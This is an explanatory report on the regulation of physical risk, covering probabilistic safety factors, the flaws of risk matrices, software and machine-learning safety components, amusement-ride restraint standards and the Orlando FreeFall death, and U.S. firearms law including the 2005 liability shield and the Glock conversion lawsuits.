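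Public feeling can also override calculations of risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although officials acknowledged in the consultation paper that there had been few deaths. HSE's limit for large accidents also came from a political decision. HSE regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit is based on the case of a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

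### Why a safety factor is not a fixed margin

Some parts, such as a lifting chain or the frame of a press, protect people by being strong enough. Their designers often use a safety factor, which compares a single value for strength with a single value for load. But chains of the same type differ in strength, and the loads on them differ from day to day.

If strength and load vary independently, and each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is

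P(failure) = Φ( −(μ_S − μ_L) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²) )

Here μ_S and μ_L are the means of strength and load, and σ_S and σ_L are their standard deviations, which measure how widely each spreads around its mean. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A part with a mean strength of 10 and a mean load of 5 has a safety factor of 2. If both standard deviations are 1, the means are 5 / √2 = 3.54 combined standard deviations apart, and the chance of failure is about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If the load's standard deviation is 2 instead, the safety factor is still 2, but the distance shrinks to 5 / √5 = 2.24 and the chance of failure rises to about 0.013, or 1 in 79, which is about 60 times as high.

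To get back to 1 in 5,000 with the more variable load, the designer would need a mean strength of 12.9, a safety factor of about 2.6. With very consistent parts and loads, where both spreads are 0.5, a factor of 1.5 would be enough. A factor that has worked well for one kind of part in one use can therefore be far too small elsewhere.

Users affect this calculation mainly through σ_L, the spread of the load. People who sometimes overload a hoist increase σ_L, and training may reduce it again. The designer can fit a stronger chain or a device that prevents the hoist from lifting an excessive load. If the device brings σ_L back from 2 to 1, the original chain is strong enough.

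The formula is least reliable at the far ends of the two curves, where failures happen, because there are few measurements there. The bell curve probably doesn't cover someone using a hoist to pull a stuck truck out of the mud.

### What a risk matrix can hide

Many organisations skip the calculation and use a *risk matrix*, a table with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox observed that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt these tables, although little research had checked whether they improved decisions.

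Cox showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a matrix has two frequency bands, split at a yearly chance of 0.1, and puts all losses from $10,000 to $100,000 in one severity band. A hazard with a yearly chance of 0.11 and a loss of $11,000 costs $1,210 a year on average. A hazard with a chance of 0.09 and a loss of $90,000 costs $8,100. The matrix rates the first higher, though the second is nearly seven times as costly. Cox found that matrices do worst when the more frequent hazards are the less severe ones, and that they can then be worse than choosing at random.

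Many matrices also number their bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) applies Cox's critique to these scales, which rank things without showing how far apart they are, so a score of 10 need not be twice as bad as a score of 5. The paper also acknowledges that people like matrices because they are simple and need little or no data. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk managers, accepts that matrices can mislead but still recommends them for workshops, where the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

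The decision tree in ISO 13849 shares one of these weaknesses. It counts both a lost finger and a death as irreversible, so they lead to the same letter. This weakness does less harm than in a matrix, because designers use the tree to set a minimum for each hazard and do not have to decide which hazards to leave alone.

### Software faults are systematic

The SIL ranges that Lundteigen and Rausand give cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out or a valve sticking. Engineers can measure how often relays fail by observing enough of them. Software does not wear out, but a programming fault is in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever certain inputs trigger it, so engineers call it a *systematic* fault.

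A systematic fault has no fixed failure rate, because how often it causes a failure depends on how the machine is used. The Therac-20's fault, for example, tripped fuses mostly when new students arrived, although the program had not changed. Duplication also helps less with software than with hardware. Two relays in series protect against either one sticking, but two computers running the same program will fail in the same way at the same time.

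In principle, a developer could measure the software's failure rate by running it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, the limit for level e, would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is roughly 3,400 years of continuous running on one machine, or more than three years on 1,000 machines. Even then, the result would hold only if future users behaved like those in the test and nobody changed the program.

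The standards therefore set requirements for how software is developed. According to DGUV, ISO 13849 now has tables of mandatory and recommended measures that depend on the performance level. Developers write a specification, then review and test the program against it at each stage. A safety plan records who is responsible for what, including later modifications. If two parallel channels differ enough in design that they are unlikely to share a fault, the requirements for the software in one of them can drop by one level.

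A manufacturer that describes its software as suitable for level e means that the developers followed the procedures for that level. Careful procedures probably leave fewer dangerous faults, but nobody can say how many remain, and the failure rate associated with level e comes from the hardware.

### Safety components that learn

Machine learning makes these checks harder to apply. Developers do not write the rules that a trained model follows, so reviewers have no written rules to compare with a specification. If the component keeps learning after installation, the version running in the factory is no longer the one the developers tested. DGUV reports that the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

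The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, requires a stricter check before some high-risk machines are sold. The directive let makers of machines on its high-risk list assess their own products where harmonised standards (those the EU officially recognises) existed. A third party must now assess six categories. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these include vehicle lifts, removable shafts that carry power from one machine to another, and cartridge-operated fixing tools, which are similar to nail guns.

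The fifth category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The sixth, in the copy of the official summary on Parltrack, is machinery with such systems built in. Pilz (2023), a manufacturer of safety controls, gives 20 January 2027 as the date from which the regulation becomes mandatory. (The EU AI Act has separate tiers of its own.)

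A component enters this tier because of how it works, regardless of its failure rate or how slight the injury it guards against. This departs from the calculations in ISO 13849, but sensibly so if nobody can calculate the failure rate. The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a component that keeps learning in the factory, but less clearly covers one that stopped learning before sale, even though a reviewer would find both equally hard to understand.

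Employers who alter their machines also take on duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk.

A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the learning part separate from the safety function. For example, a model may set a conveyor's speed while a conventional circuit cuts the power as soon as someone opens the gate. The Therac-20's protective circuits similarly guarded against faults in its software.

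## Amusement rides: restraint classes and the rider's legal duties

Amusement parks have little chance to train riders the way factories can train workers, because staff usually meet riders only a few minutes before strapping them in, and many riders are children. Riders also control very little, because the manufacturer designs the ride and the park's staff load, start and stop it. Even so, some American states have laws that list riders' duties, and the industry blames most injuries on guests who ignore the rules or ride with a medical condition.

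### Five classes of restraint

F2291, a voluntary standard from ASTM International, sorts ride restraints into five classes according to the strength and direction of the forces on the rider. If a ride presses people into their seats, the seats provide most of the restraint. But even a small acceleration that lifts riders may require the highest class, according to the ride design firm CAVU.

The designer calculates the ride's sustained accelerations (those lasting at least 200 milliseconds) and plots them on a diagram with five areas, one for each restraint class. The table gives the minimum requirements in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Design of Amusement Rides and Devices* (2023).

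| Class | Restraint | Who can open it | Check before each ride | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | – | – |
| 2 | Latching; riders may share one | Rider or operator | None required | None required |
| 3 | Latching and adjustable; riders may share one | Rider or operator | Operator looks or tests by hand | None required |
| 4 | Locking and adjustable, one per rider | Operator only | Operator looks or tests by hand | Second locking device |
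| 5 | Locking and adjustable, one per rider | Operator only | As in Class 4, plus a monitor that stops the ride or keeps it from starting if it detects a fault | Second locking device, and either a second restraint or a single fail-safe one |

A *latching* restraint stays shut until someone, possibly the rider, deliberately opens it. A *locking* restraint has a release that the rider cannot reach. A *fail-safe* restraint keeps the rider safe when it fails in normal and expected ways. From Class 4 upwards, riders cannot release their own restraints, and in Class 5 the ride also depends less on an attendant's visual check of the lap bars.

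The restraint classes are conservative at the low end. Smith (2005) points out in *Human Factors Review of Restraint Failures on Mobile Amusement Rides* that the forces on a person sitting upright in a motionless chair correspond to Class 2. A ride in this class needs a latching restraint unless riders have enough support, such as a handrail or footrest.

Designers must also write a *ride analysis*, in which they identify the hazards and explain how the design deals with them. This can lead to a higher or lower class than the one the diagram gives. They may have to consider, for instance, how high the seats are above the ground or whether the ride could stop upside down.

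### Margins for force and reach

F2291 also limits how strongly a ride may accelerate its riders, and for how long. The designer has to confirm by measurement, before the ride opens, that it stays within the limits. When a ride pushes people in two directions at once, the combined limit is an ellipse:

(a₁ / L₁)² + (a₂ / L₂)² ≤ 1

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accelerations in the two directions, and L₁ and L₂ are the highest accelerations the standard allows for 200 milliseconds in each direction alone. A ride at 80 percent of its sideways limit may therefore reach at most 60 percent of its vertical limit at the same moment, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

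The limits are also stricter when acceleration changes rapidly. If sustained forwards, backwards or sideways accelerations peak less than 200 milliseconds apart, the limit on the peaks drops by half. After more than three seconds of lift, the limit on downward force is lower for the next six seconds.

These margins are for typical bodies. ASTM set no limits for people with specific physical limitations because it had too little data. It also did not address sustained exposures longer than 90 seconds. A designer may exceed the limits by justifying this in the ride analysis, with a review by an expert on how motion affects the body.

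To set the margin around the rider's body, the designer starts with a man larger than 95 percent of men, or a boy larger than 95 percent of boys on a children's ride, and adds at least 3 inches to the reach of his arms and legs. ASTM treats the result as roughly the 99.9th percentile. The designer then adds another 3 inches of clear space, which protects a rider who sticks an arm out, whether or not the rules allow it. The margin may not protect a rider who stands up, because the designer assumes the rider is sitting properly.

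Seats and restraints also have to withstand the forces of the ride and the "reasonably foreseeable actions" of its riders. The maker must add the force of riders bracing themselves to the standard's other loads. Loads vary partly because of riders, and in the strength-and-load calculation for machinery, more variation requires a stronger part. A powered restraint must not press on a rider with more than 18 pounds of force, even if one element of the force-limiting system fails.

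When choosing a restraint, designers may assume that park staff will enforce the height requirement, so a lap bar that fits everyone over 48 inches tall can be unsafe if an attendant lets a smaller child on. A manufacturer can keep selling an older design that doesn't meet the current standard if the public has used it for at least five years and no significant design failure remains unresolved. The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Design of Amusement Rides and Devices* (2026) keeps this exemption.

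### Who inspects the rides

CPSC, the agency that proposed the saw rule, has authority over rides that travel with carnivals and fairs. According to Smith, who worked there, it has no authority over rides fixed at a permanent site, including most roller coasters and drop towers at theme parks. Regulating fixed rides is therefore left to the states. Smith also found no mandatory federal standards for either kind of ride.

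In Florida, the Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services inspects permanent rides twice a year. It does not inspect parks with more than 1,000 employees, according to a letter to members from the Florida Attractions Association, the parks' trade group. In the letter, written after the state's 2019 legislative session, the association called the department's new ride rules "burdensome and unnecessary".

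### What the law expects of riders

Kansas is one of the places where riders have legal duties. Under section 44-1607 (Kansas Legislature, 2023), anyone who goes on a ride accepts the inherent risks of which "an ordinary prudent person is or should be aware." Riders must use ordinary judgment, obey all written and spoken instructions, stay off rides while under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and fasten every safety device provided. They must not disable a safety device or stretch their arms and legs outside the seating area unless staff tell them to. Parents and guardians must reasonably ensure that children comply.

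Pennsylvania's list of rider duties, as FindLaw reproduces it, is longer and includes not throwing things and not getting off until the operator says so. Anyone aged 14 or over who avoids paying the fare counts as a trespasser. The duties do not apply to people who cannot understand the rules because of deafness, blindness, mental limitation or a language barrier. The Kansas section has no such exceptions. Pennsylvania also protects operators from liability for turning away someone who seems drunk, if they have reasonable grounds, so staff have less reason to hesitate.

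Neither section sets a penalty. They are probably used mainly in lawsuits, where a park can argue that a rider who broke a duty shares the fault. They may also encourage some people to behave. But the duties are instructions, which rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, and a rider who follows all of them can still be hurt if the harness does not fit.

### Do guests cause most injuries?

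In its advice page *Safety is the Amusement Park Industry's No. 1 Priority*, IAAPA, the attractions industry's global trade association, attributes most injuries to guests who did not follow the posted guidelines or who rode with a pre-existing medical condition.

IAAPA also pays for the main survey of injuries on fixed rides in the United States and Canada. The National Safety Council's *North America Fixed-Site Amusement Ride Safety Report, 2024 Update* (2025) is based on usable answers from 222 of an estimated 443 facilities. The council, a safety charity, estimated 1,495 injuries in about 1.92 billion rides. Of these, 118 were serious, meaning the person died or spent more than 24 hours in hospital. That is about one serious injury per 16 million rides. Roller coasters had 1.27 injuries of any severity per million rides, compared with 0.59 on family and adult rides and 0.46 on children's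 rides.

According to the survey, 69 percent of the injuries came from the motion of the ride and 31 percent happened while people were getting on or off. These figures don't show who was at fault. Injuries from ride motion would presumably include both those caused by a coaster jerking a passenger's neck and those caused by a passenger standing up and falling.

Fifty-four respondents, answering on behalf of 160 facilities, responded to an optional question about the causes of injuries. On average, they said guest behaviour contributed to 66 percent of injuries, technical faults to 15 percent and operations to 9 percent. This is the best recent support for the industry's claim, but the parks were judging accidents for which they might have to pay.

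The 66 percent may also include injuries in which behaviour played no part, because the survey's guest category covers medical conditions, including ones the guest did not know about. The council reports that behaviour played a part in 76 percent of the injuries in that category. If 66 percent is the figure for the whole category, as the council seems to present it, behaviour contributed to about half of all injuries (0.66 × 0.76 = 0.50).

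State agencies once reported even higher shares. Smith cites 76 percent for rider error in Florida and more than 80 percent for "human error or horseplay" in Ohio, but notes that agencies often defined such terms poorly. Oklahoma attributed all 25 of its reported incidents to rider error, although four also involved a mechanical malfunction. A report of rider error therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the ride.

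#### Watching riders who do not get hurt

Injury reports cannot show how often people break the rules without getting hurt, so measuring that requires watching ordinary riders. Woodcock (2007), in *Rider errors and amusement ride safety*, compared riders' behavior with the posted rules at three carnival midways. Her study covered 103 rides and more than 5,000 *ride exposures* (one exposure is one person taking one ride).

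Riders made errors in 1.4 percent of exposures. Most were mistakes, where riders did what they intended but misunderstood what was safe or allowed, and fewer were slips of action or memory. Many of the errors also broke the rules. The most common was leaning out or extending an arm or leg, and operators rarely intervened.

Most of the mistakes made sense once Woodcock considered what people wanted, such as being with friends, a stronger sensation or convenience. She suggests finding out whether ride features could help people reach those goals safely, rather than simply forbidding the behaviour. In a later essay, *When the worst happens*, she judges that a rider's error is more likely to be a miscalculation or misunderstanding than misbehaviour.

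Her study counted errors but not injuries, so it cannot test the industry's claim by itself. A rough comparison with the 2024 survey is still useful, although one covers carnivals and the other permanent parks. Suppose that riders make errors in 1.4 percent of all rides and that those rides account for 66 percent of injuries. A ride with an error would then be about 137 times as likely to end in injury as one without:

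(0.66 / 0.014) / (0.34 / 0.986) ≈ 137

But riders would make 14,000 errors per million rides, and those errors would cause only about 0.5 injuries (0.66 × the survey's overall rate of 0.78 injuries per million rides), or one injury for roughly every 27,000 errors. Following the rules would matter a great deal to the individual rider, yet the rides would already tolerate nearly all rule-breaking. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower, but the rides would still tolerate nearly all of it.

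#### When restraints fail

In his review for CPSC, Smith collected 43 incidents from federal and state investigations, nearly all on mobile rides, in which someone left the riding position. Six people died. In at least 12 incidents the restraint opened, loosened or came off unexpectedly, and in at least 10 the rider deliberately opened it or squirmed out.

Investigators would normally class those 10 cases as rider misconduct, but in four the rider was three or younger, and in two others the rider had a mental disability. One two-year-old opened his restraint and stepped off to visit his sister. Only a few involved the usual reckless guest, such as two men who pulled their legs out from under the lap bar to sit sideways.

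In five of the 10 incidents the operator was not paying attention, and in two of those he was pressing the start button with his back to the riders. In at least six of the 10, the operator noticed and tried to stop or slow the ride, but too late.

Smith expected warnings to do little, because a frightened toddler will try to get out anyway and a thrill-seeker may treat a warning as optional. For any ride that could throw a person out, he thought the best protection against a restraint opening unexpectedly was a second restraint. To stop riders from freeing themselves, he favoured restraints they cannot open or squirm out of, although he doubted that anyone could easily make a ride rider-proof.

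Smith's cases are not a random sample, since each was serious or unusual enough for someone to investigate, and they give no rates. He also wrote as a member of staff, without the Commission's endorsement. The cases do show that "rider error" covers very different people, many of whom could not have understood a duty to stay seated. Based on all these sources, guests' behaviour probably contributes to a large share of injuries. The evidence does not show that most injured guests knowingly ignored the rules, or that stricter rules would prevent more injuries than better restraints.

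### The Orlando FreeFall

On 24 March 2022, Tyre Sampson, a 14-year-old from the St. Louis area, got on the Orlando FreeFall at ICON Park in Florida, a ride that lifted 30 people up a 430-foot tower and dropped them. He weighed 383 pounds, and the ride's manual set a limit of 287, according to *Florida hits amusement park ride operator with $250,000 fine and lifetime ban* (Anderson, 2022).

A harness came down over each rider's shoulders. Unless a sensor detected that it had come down far enough, the safety lights stayed off and the ride would not start. Sampson's lights came on, but when magnets slowed the fall about 70 feet above the ground, he slid out feet first between the harness and the seat. According to the accident report, quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *ICON Park ride death*, the harness was still down and locked when the ride stopped.

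Engineers hired by the state measured the widest gap between harness and seat at which the lights still came on. East Idaho News reports that the gap averaged 3.33 inches on the unadjusted seats, but was 7.19 inches on Sampson's seat and 6.51 inches on one other. Someone had loosened, moved and retightened the sensors on those two seats. The engineers found no electrical or mechanical failure and named the misadjusted sensors as the primary cause.

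They also put two tall people in the seat with openings of 6 to 10 inches, and both slipped through the restraint. iNFOnews reports that each weighed between 200 and 300 pounds. Enforcing the weight limit would have saved Sampson, but some riders within the limit might still have been unsafe in the adjusted seats.

The ride had the kind of monitor that Class 5 requires, and the monitor worked. But it could only detect whether the harness had reached the sensor, and moving the sensor removed the safety margin. A seat belt would not have depended on the sensor. Most drop rides have belts as well as harnesses, and Sampson's family said in their lawsuit that belts would have cost $22 a seat, or $660 for all 30. Leaving them out did not necessarily breach F2291, which accepts one fail-safe restraint in place of two. Nobody established that a belt would have held Sampson, but if it had been too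 short to buckle, the attendant would have had a clear sign that he did not fit.

The state directed its case at the operator, Orlando Slingshot. According to WKMG's *Orlando FreeFall owner seeks hearing, argues against state findings in teen's death* (2022), officials alleged that the company had told attendants to put larger guests in seats 1 and 2, the two with the moved sensors. They said the company had no training manual and that none of the staff on duty had read the manufacturer's manual. Two employees' training certificates were signed on the night of the accident, although the document suggested the training had taken place in February.

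Orlando Slingshot asked for a formal hearing to dispute whether the adjustment had violated the manufacturer's requirements. It also blamed "improper employee conduct" and suspended two workers. In February 2023 the company settled with the state, paid a $250,000 fine and agreed never to operate the drop tower in Florida again, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando FreeFall owner reaches settlement to begin dismantling ride*. The hearing never took place, so the allegations about training and seating remain unproven.

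A duty like the one in Kansas would probably not have required Sampson to do anything differently. He used the only restraint provided, staff let him ride, and he had no way of knowing that the gap at his seat was twice as large as usual. His parents argued that the companies should have warned him about the danger for someone of his size.

#### A verdict without a defence

Sampson's parents sued the ride's owner, manufacturer and landlord. The owner, Orlando Slingshot, and the landlord, ICON Park, settled. In December 2024 a jury ordered the Austrian manufacturer, Funtime, to pay $310 million, half to each parent. ABC News' *Jury awards $310 million to parents of teen killed in fall* (2024) reports that Funtime never appeared in court and that the trial lasted one day. The jury had to decide how much the family should receive, according to WKMG's *Jury rules Orlando FreeFall manufacturer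 to pay $310M to family of teen*.

The verdict therefore did not test Funtime's defence. The company could have argued that the operator altered the sensor after delivery and seated a boy a third heavier than the limit in its manual. The family could have replied that a designer should expect operators to make room for large, paying guests, and should not let a ride start with a 7-inch gap. In a contested trial, the court would have had to decide whether the adjustment was foreseeable misuse. The parents also need an order from an Austrian court to collect the money.

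#### Florida's 2023 law

Florida passed the Tyre Sampson Act in May 2023. The act deals mainly with certification and oversight, according to the abstract in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 902* (2023). It requires a commissioning and certification report for permanent rides that open in the state after a set date, and it changes when owners must report accidents and when the state may impound a ride. WKMG reports that the act also requires both a seat belt and a harness on rides taller than 100 feet, but the abstract does not include this rule.

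The state inspected the FreeFall on 20 December 2021, three months before the accident, and noted no deficiencies, according to Attractions Magazine's *Safety features were altered on Orlando Free Fall ride where teen died*. Under the new rules, owners must submit affidavits that record any major modification, its date and who authorised it, as the Florida Attractions Association told its members. The Florida Senate's *Senate Amendment* (2023) also requires owners, on request, to show how they load riders and to provide the correct position and measurements of the restraints. An inspector who compared those measurements with seat 1 would probably have noticed that its restraint gap was about 4 inches too wide.

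## Firearms: a regime built on the user's responsibility, and the laws that now reach the design

No park or employer supervises someone who keeps a gun at home, and a gun must be able to injure people to be useful. American law deals with this mostly by regulating whether the owner may buy a gun, where he may carry it and what he may do with it. The manufacturer has few duties about how the gun works, and since 2005 a federal law has protected it from most lawsuits over crimes committed with its guns. Several states are now trying to shift more of the burden of safety to the gun's design.

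### Outside product-safety law

CPSC proposed a safety rule for saws but cannot propose one for guns, because in 1976 Congress barred it from making any ruling or order that "restricts the manufacture or sale of firearms" or their ammunition. *A Public Health Approach to Regulating Firearms as Consumer Products* (Vernick and Teret, 2000) notes the irony that CPSC may still regulate BB guns and toy guns. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, enforces specific gun laws but has no general power over gun design either.

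This matters most when a model turns out to be faulty. Sturm Ruger sold a replica of an old-West revolver that lacked a modern safety feature and could fire if dropped or bumped. According to Vernick and Teret, the company began a voluntary recall only after numerous deaths, injuries and lawsuits, and many unrepaired revolvers stayed in circulation. No federal system tracked gun injuries by model, as the CPSC's does for other products, so there was little chance of spotting the fault early.

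*Accidental Shootings* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined how many accidental deaths could be prevented by a childproof safety that engages automatically and a device that shows whether a gun is loaded. It advised Congress to give CPSC clear authority over the risk of injury from guns. Members introduced a bill, but it did not become law. The broad exclusion of guns from CPSC's authority protects buyers from a regulator who might ban guns in the name of safety, but it also rules out a standard that would only stop a revolver from firing when dropped.

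### Tiers for weapons and buyers

Machine guns, which keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger, are in the strictest tier. Their owners have had to register them since the 1930s, and Vernick and Teret credit registration with keeping machine guns very rare in crime. Silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns also require registration. But in October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing that requirement for them and certain other guns, according to *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* (Williams, 2026).

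Handguns must pass a test of size and safety features before they can be imported. Vernick and Teret found no comparable federal test for handguns made in the United States, so a handgun's risk tier depended on where it was made rather than how hazardous it was.

Federal law also bars people with felony convictions and several other groups from having guns. Licensed dealers must run a background check, and they may sell rifles and shotguns only to buyers 18 or older and handguns only to buyers 21 or older. *Young Gun Buyers Win In Court* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court held the handgun age limit unconstitutional in 2025 and that the government has since said it will not enforce it anywhere. The groups that sued still want a court order, because they have seen no evidence that ATF has told dealers to sell handguns to buyers aged 18 to 20.

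Since August 2026, Colorado has required anyone buying certain semiautomatic firearms to have an eligibility card and complete a 12-hour course, or a four-hour one if they have already taken hunter education (Webb, *Judge denies preliminary injunction to block gun control law*). In November a federal judge refused to suspend the law but let the challenge to the permit scheme continue (Konieczny, 2026, *Colo. Judge Docks Challenge To Semiauto Gun Purchase Law*). The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents injuries.

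Nearly all of these tiers are based on the harm a dangerous person could do with the weapon, or on how trustworthy lawmakers consider the buyer. Apart from the import test, they have little to do with whether the gun's design protects the owner's family from accidents.

### What safety devices could prevent

A *personalised gun* fires only for an authorised user, who might unlock it by entering a code. A *loaded-chamber indicator* shows whether a round is ready to fire. A *magazine safety* keeps a pistol from firing when the magazine, which holds the ammunition, is out. A round can still be in the chamber at that point, and people have shot themselves or others because they thought the pistol was empty. Vernick and Teret report that 11 percent of 1998 pistol models had a loaded-chamber indicator and 14 percent had a magazine safety.

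In *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths* (2003), Vernick, O’Brien and colleagues estimated how many deaths the three devices could have prevented. They examined all 117 gun deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee from 1991 to 1998 that officials had recorded as accidental or of undetermined intent. They noted the victim, shooter, weapon and circumstances of each death, then used set rules to classify it as preventable, possibly preventable or not preventable by each device.

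| Device | Deaths judged preventable | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised gun | 43 | 37% |
| Loaded-chamber indicator | 23 | 20% |
| Magazine safety | 5 | 4% |
| At least one of the three | 52 | 44% |

The first three rows add up to more than 52 because some deaths fell under more than one device. Personalised guns account for 43 of the 52, so the other two devices together add only nine. Personalised guns were the hardest of the three to buy. By 2000, manufacturers had held patents on them for many years but had generally not made any. Deaths involving children were more than three times as likely to be preventable as other deaths.

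These are judgements about past cases, not results from a trial comparing owners who had the devices with owners who didn't. The loaded-chamber indicator is the most doubtful because it is only a warning. It helps only if the person holding the gun looks at it and knows what it means, which a small child won't. The other two devices block the shot themselves, though an owner can leave a personalised gun unlocked. He might also trust the lock and store the gun less carefully, much as woodworkers predicted for the saw brake.

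The study's results, projected to the whole country, suggest that the devices might have prevented 442 deaths in 2000, equal to roughly 1.4 percent of the more than 32,000 gun deaths in 1997. The share is small because the study did not cover suicides and homicides, which make up most gun deaths. Vernick and Teret think personalised guns could prevent some of those too, such as a teenager's suicide with a parent's gun or a murder with a stolen one.

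The projection also assumes that every gun in the country has the devices. In 1998, American factories made about 1.2 million handguns and importers brought in 532,000, while civilians already owned about 65 million. At that rate, replacing them all would have taken about 38 years, even if each new handgun had replaced an old one. A storage rule, by contrast, can apply to existing guns as soon as it takes effect.

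In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, the research organisation RAND gave its highest rating to the evidence that child-access prevention laws reduce gun suicides and accidental shootings among young people. These laws penalise adults who leave guns where children can get at them. They place a duty on the user, but a locked cabinet works whether or not the child remembers a safety lesson. Vernick and colleagues studied only devices, so their 44 percent figure cannot show whether better guns or better storage would save more children.

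### The 2005 liability shield

Without a regulator, an injured person can still sue, as Osorio did over his saw. In October 2005, Congress barred most such suits over guns. The *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (GovInfo, 2005) prohibits anyone from bringing a "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court, and it required courts to dismiss pending ones immediately. The term covers suits against a maker, seller or trade association over harm from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun by the person suing or someone else, according to USLegal's *Qualified Civil Liability Action Law and Legal Definition*.

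The Act has six exceptions. A suit can go ahead if it concerns:

- a seller with a criminal conviction for supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime;
- *negligent entrustment*, which PolicyRisk summarises as giving a gun to someone the seller knew or should have known would use it dangerously (the same exception covers some breaches of safety laws);
- a maker or seller that knowingly violated a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a close enough cause for the law to count (lawyers call this the *predicate exception*);
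- a broken contract or warranty;
- a defect in design or manufacture that injures someone when he uses the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way;
- enforcement of federal gun laws by the US Attorney General.

The defect exception does not apply if somebody fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, because the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. The owner of a revolver that goes off when it falls can therefore sue over its design, but someone shot by a robber generally cannot. Ordinary product law is harder on makers, who may have to pay for injuries from misuse they could have foreseen, as Ryobi did in Osorio's case.

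Linda Mullenix, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that Congress should repeal the Act because it gives the public nothing in return for the immunity. Legal Theory Blog's *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (2026) reproduces her abstract, which describes an April 2026 bill that would give energy companies immunity modelled on the Act. Some people have proposed similar immunity for AI developers.

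### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Mexico tried to use the predicate exception. It sued seven American gun manufacturers in Massachusetts, alleging that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to Mexican traffickers. The trial court dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the manufacturers. It held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers helped dealers break the law (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). A merchant does not become liable merely by knowing that some customers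 will commit crimes with her goods. To aid and abet a crime, she must take part in it and want it to succeed.

The Court still confirmed that the predicate exception can make a manufacturer liable for what a third party did with its gun if the manufacturer itself broke a relevant law. It also found no need to decide how directly the violation must cause the harm, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes. Several American states and cities were already suing one manufacturer over the design of its guns, and both sides in those cases claimed the ruling helped them.

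### Who answers for a converted pistol?

Those suits are about Glock, the Austrian company whose semiautomatic pistols are among the most popular in the United States. A semiautomatic pistol fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Criminals turn some of them into machine guns with an illegal add-on called a *switch*, which other companies make. American police recovered 11,088 conversion devices for all kinds of guns from 2019 to 2023, more than half of them in 2023, according to federal figures cited by Everytown (2025), a gun-control group involved in several of the suits.

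Minneapolis has the clearest local figures. Its gunshot detection system recorded 16 incidents of automatic fire in 2020, 194 in 2021, 283 in 2022 and 257 in 2023, according to *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office is suing Glock, and the sensors do not show which company made the pistol. But a rise this large is hard to explain by measurement alone.

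The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments most fully. Glock argues that its pistols are lawful and safe when they leave the factory, and that they become machine guns only because somebody later commits a crime, since federal law makes it a crime merely to possess a switch. It says that a defect must exist when the company sells the product, and that a criminal's later alteration breaks the chain of cause and effect. It also argues that New Jersey's law, which requires gun companies to adopt "reasonable controls", is too vague for a company to know what it must do.

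New Jersey replies that it is suing over Glock's own conduct. The state alleges that Glock knew how easily criminals could convert its pistols, ignored repeated requests from police and officials to change the design, and had shown in Europe that it could make the change. Under the state's product law, a maker is liable for misuse that was "objectively foreseeable", and New Jersey argues that this includes criminal misuse. Minnesota says Glock has known of the problem since at least 1988 and promotes the "fun" of shooting a fully automatic Glock.

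Judges in Minnesota, Chicago and New Jersey let the suits against Glock go ahead in 2025. In August Judge Christian Sande held that Minnesota had sufficiently alleged that the conversions were foreseeable and that Glock knew about them. In September Judge Allen Walker ruled that Chicago's claims fell within an exception to the 2005 Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025). In October Judge Lisa Adubato rejected Glock's motion in New Jersey. At this stage courts assume the allegations are true, so none of these judges has decided whether Glock did anything wrong.

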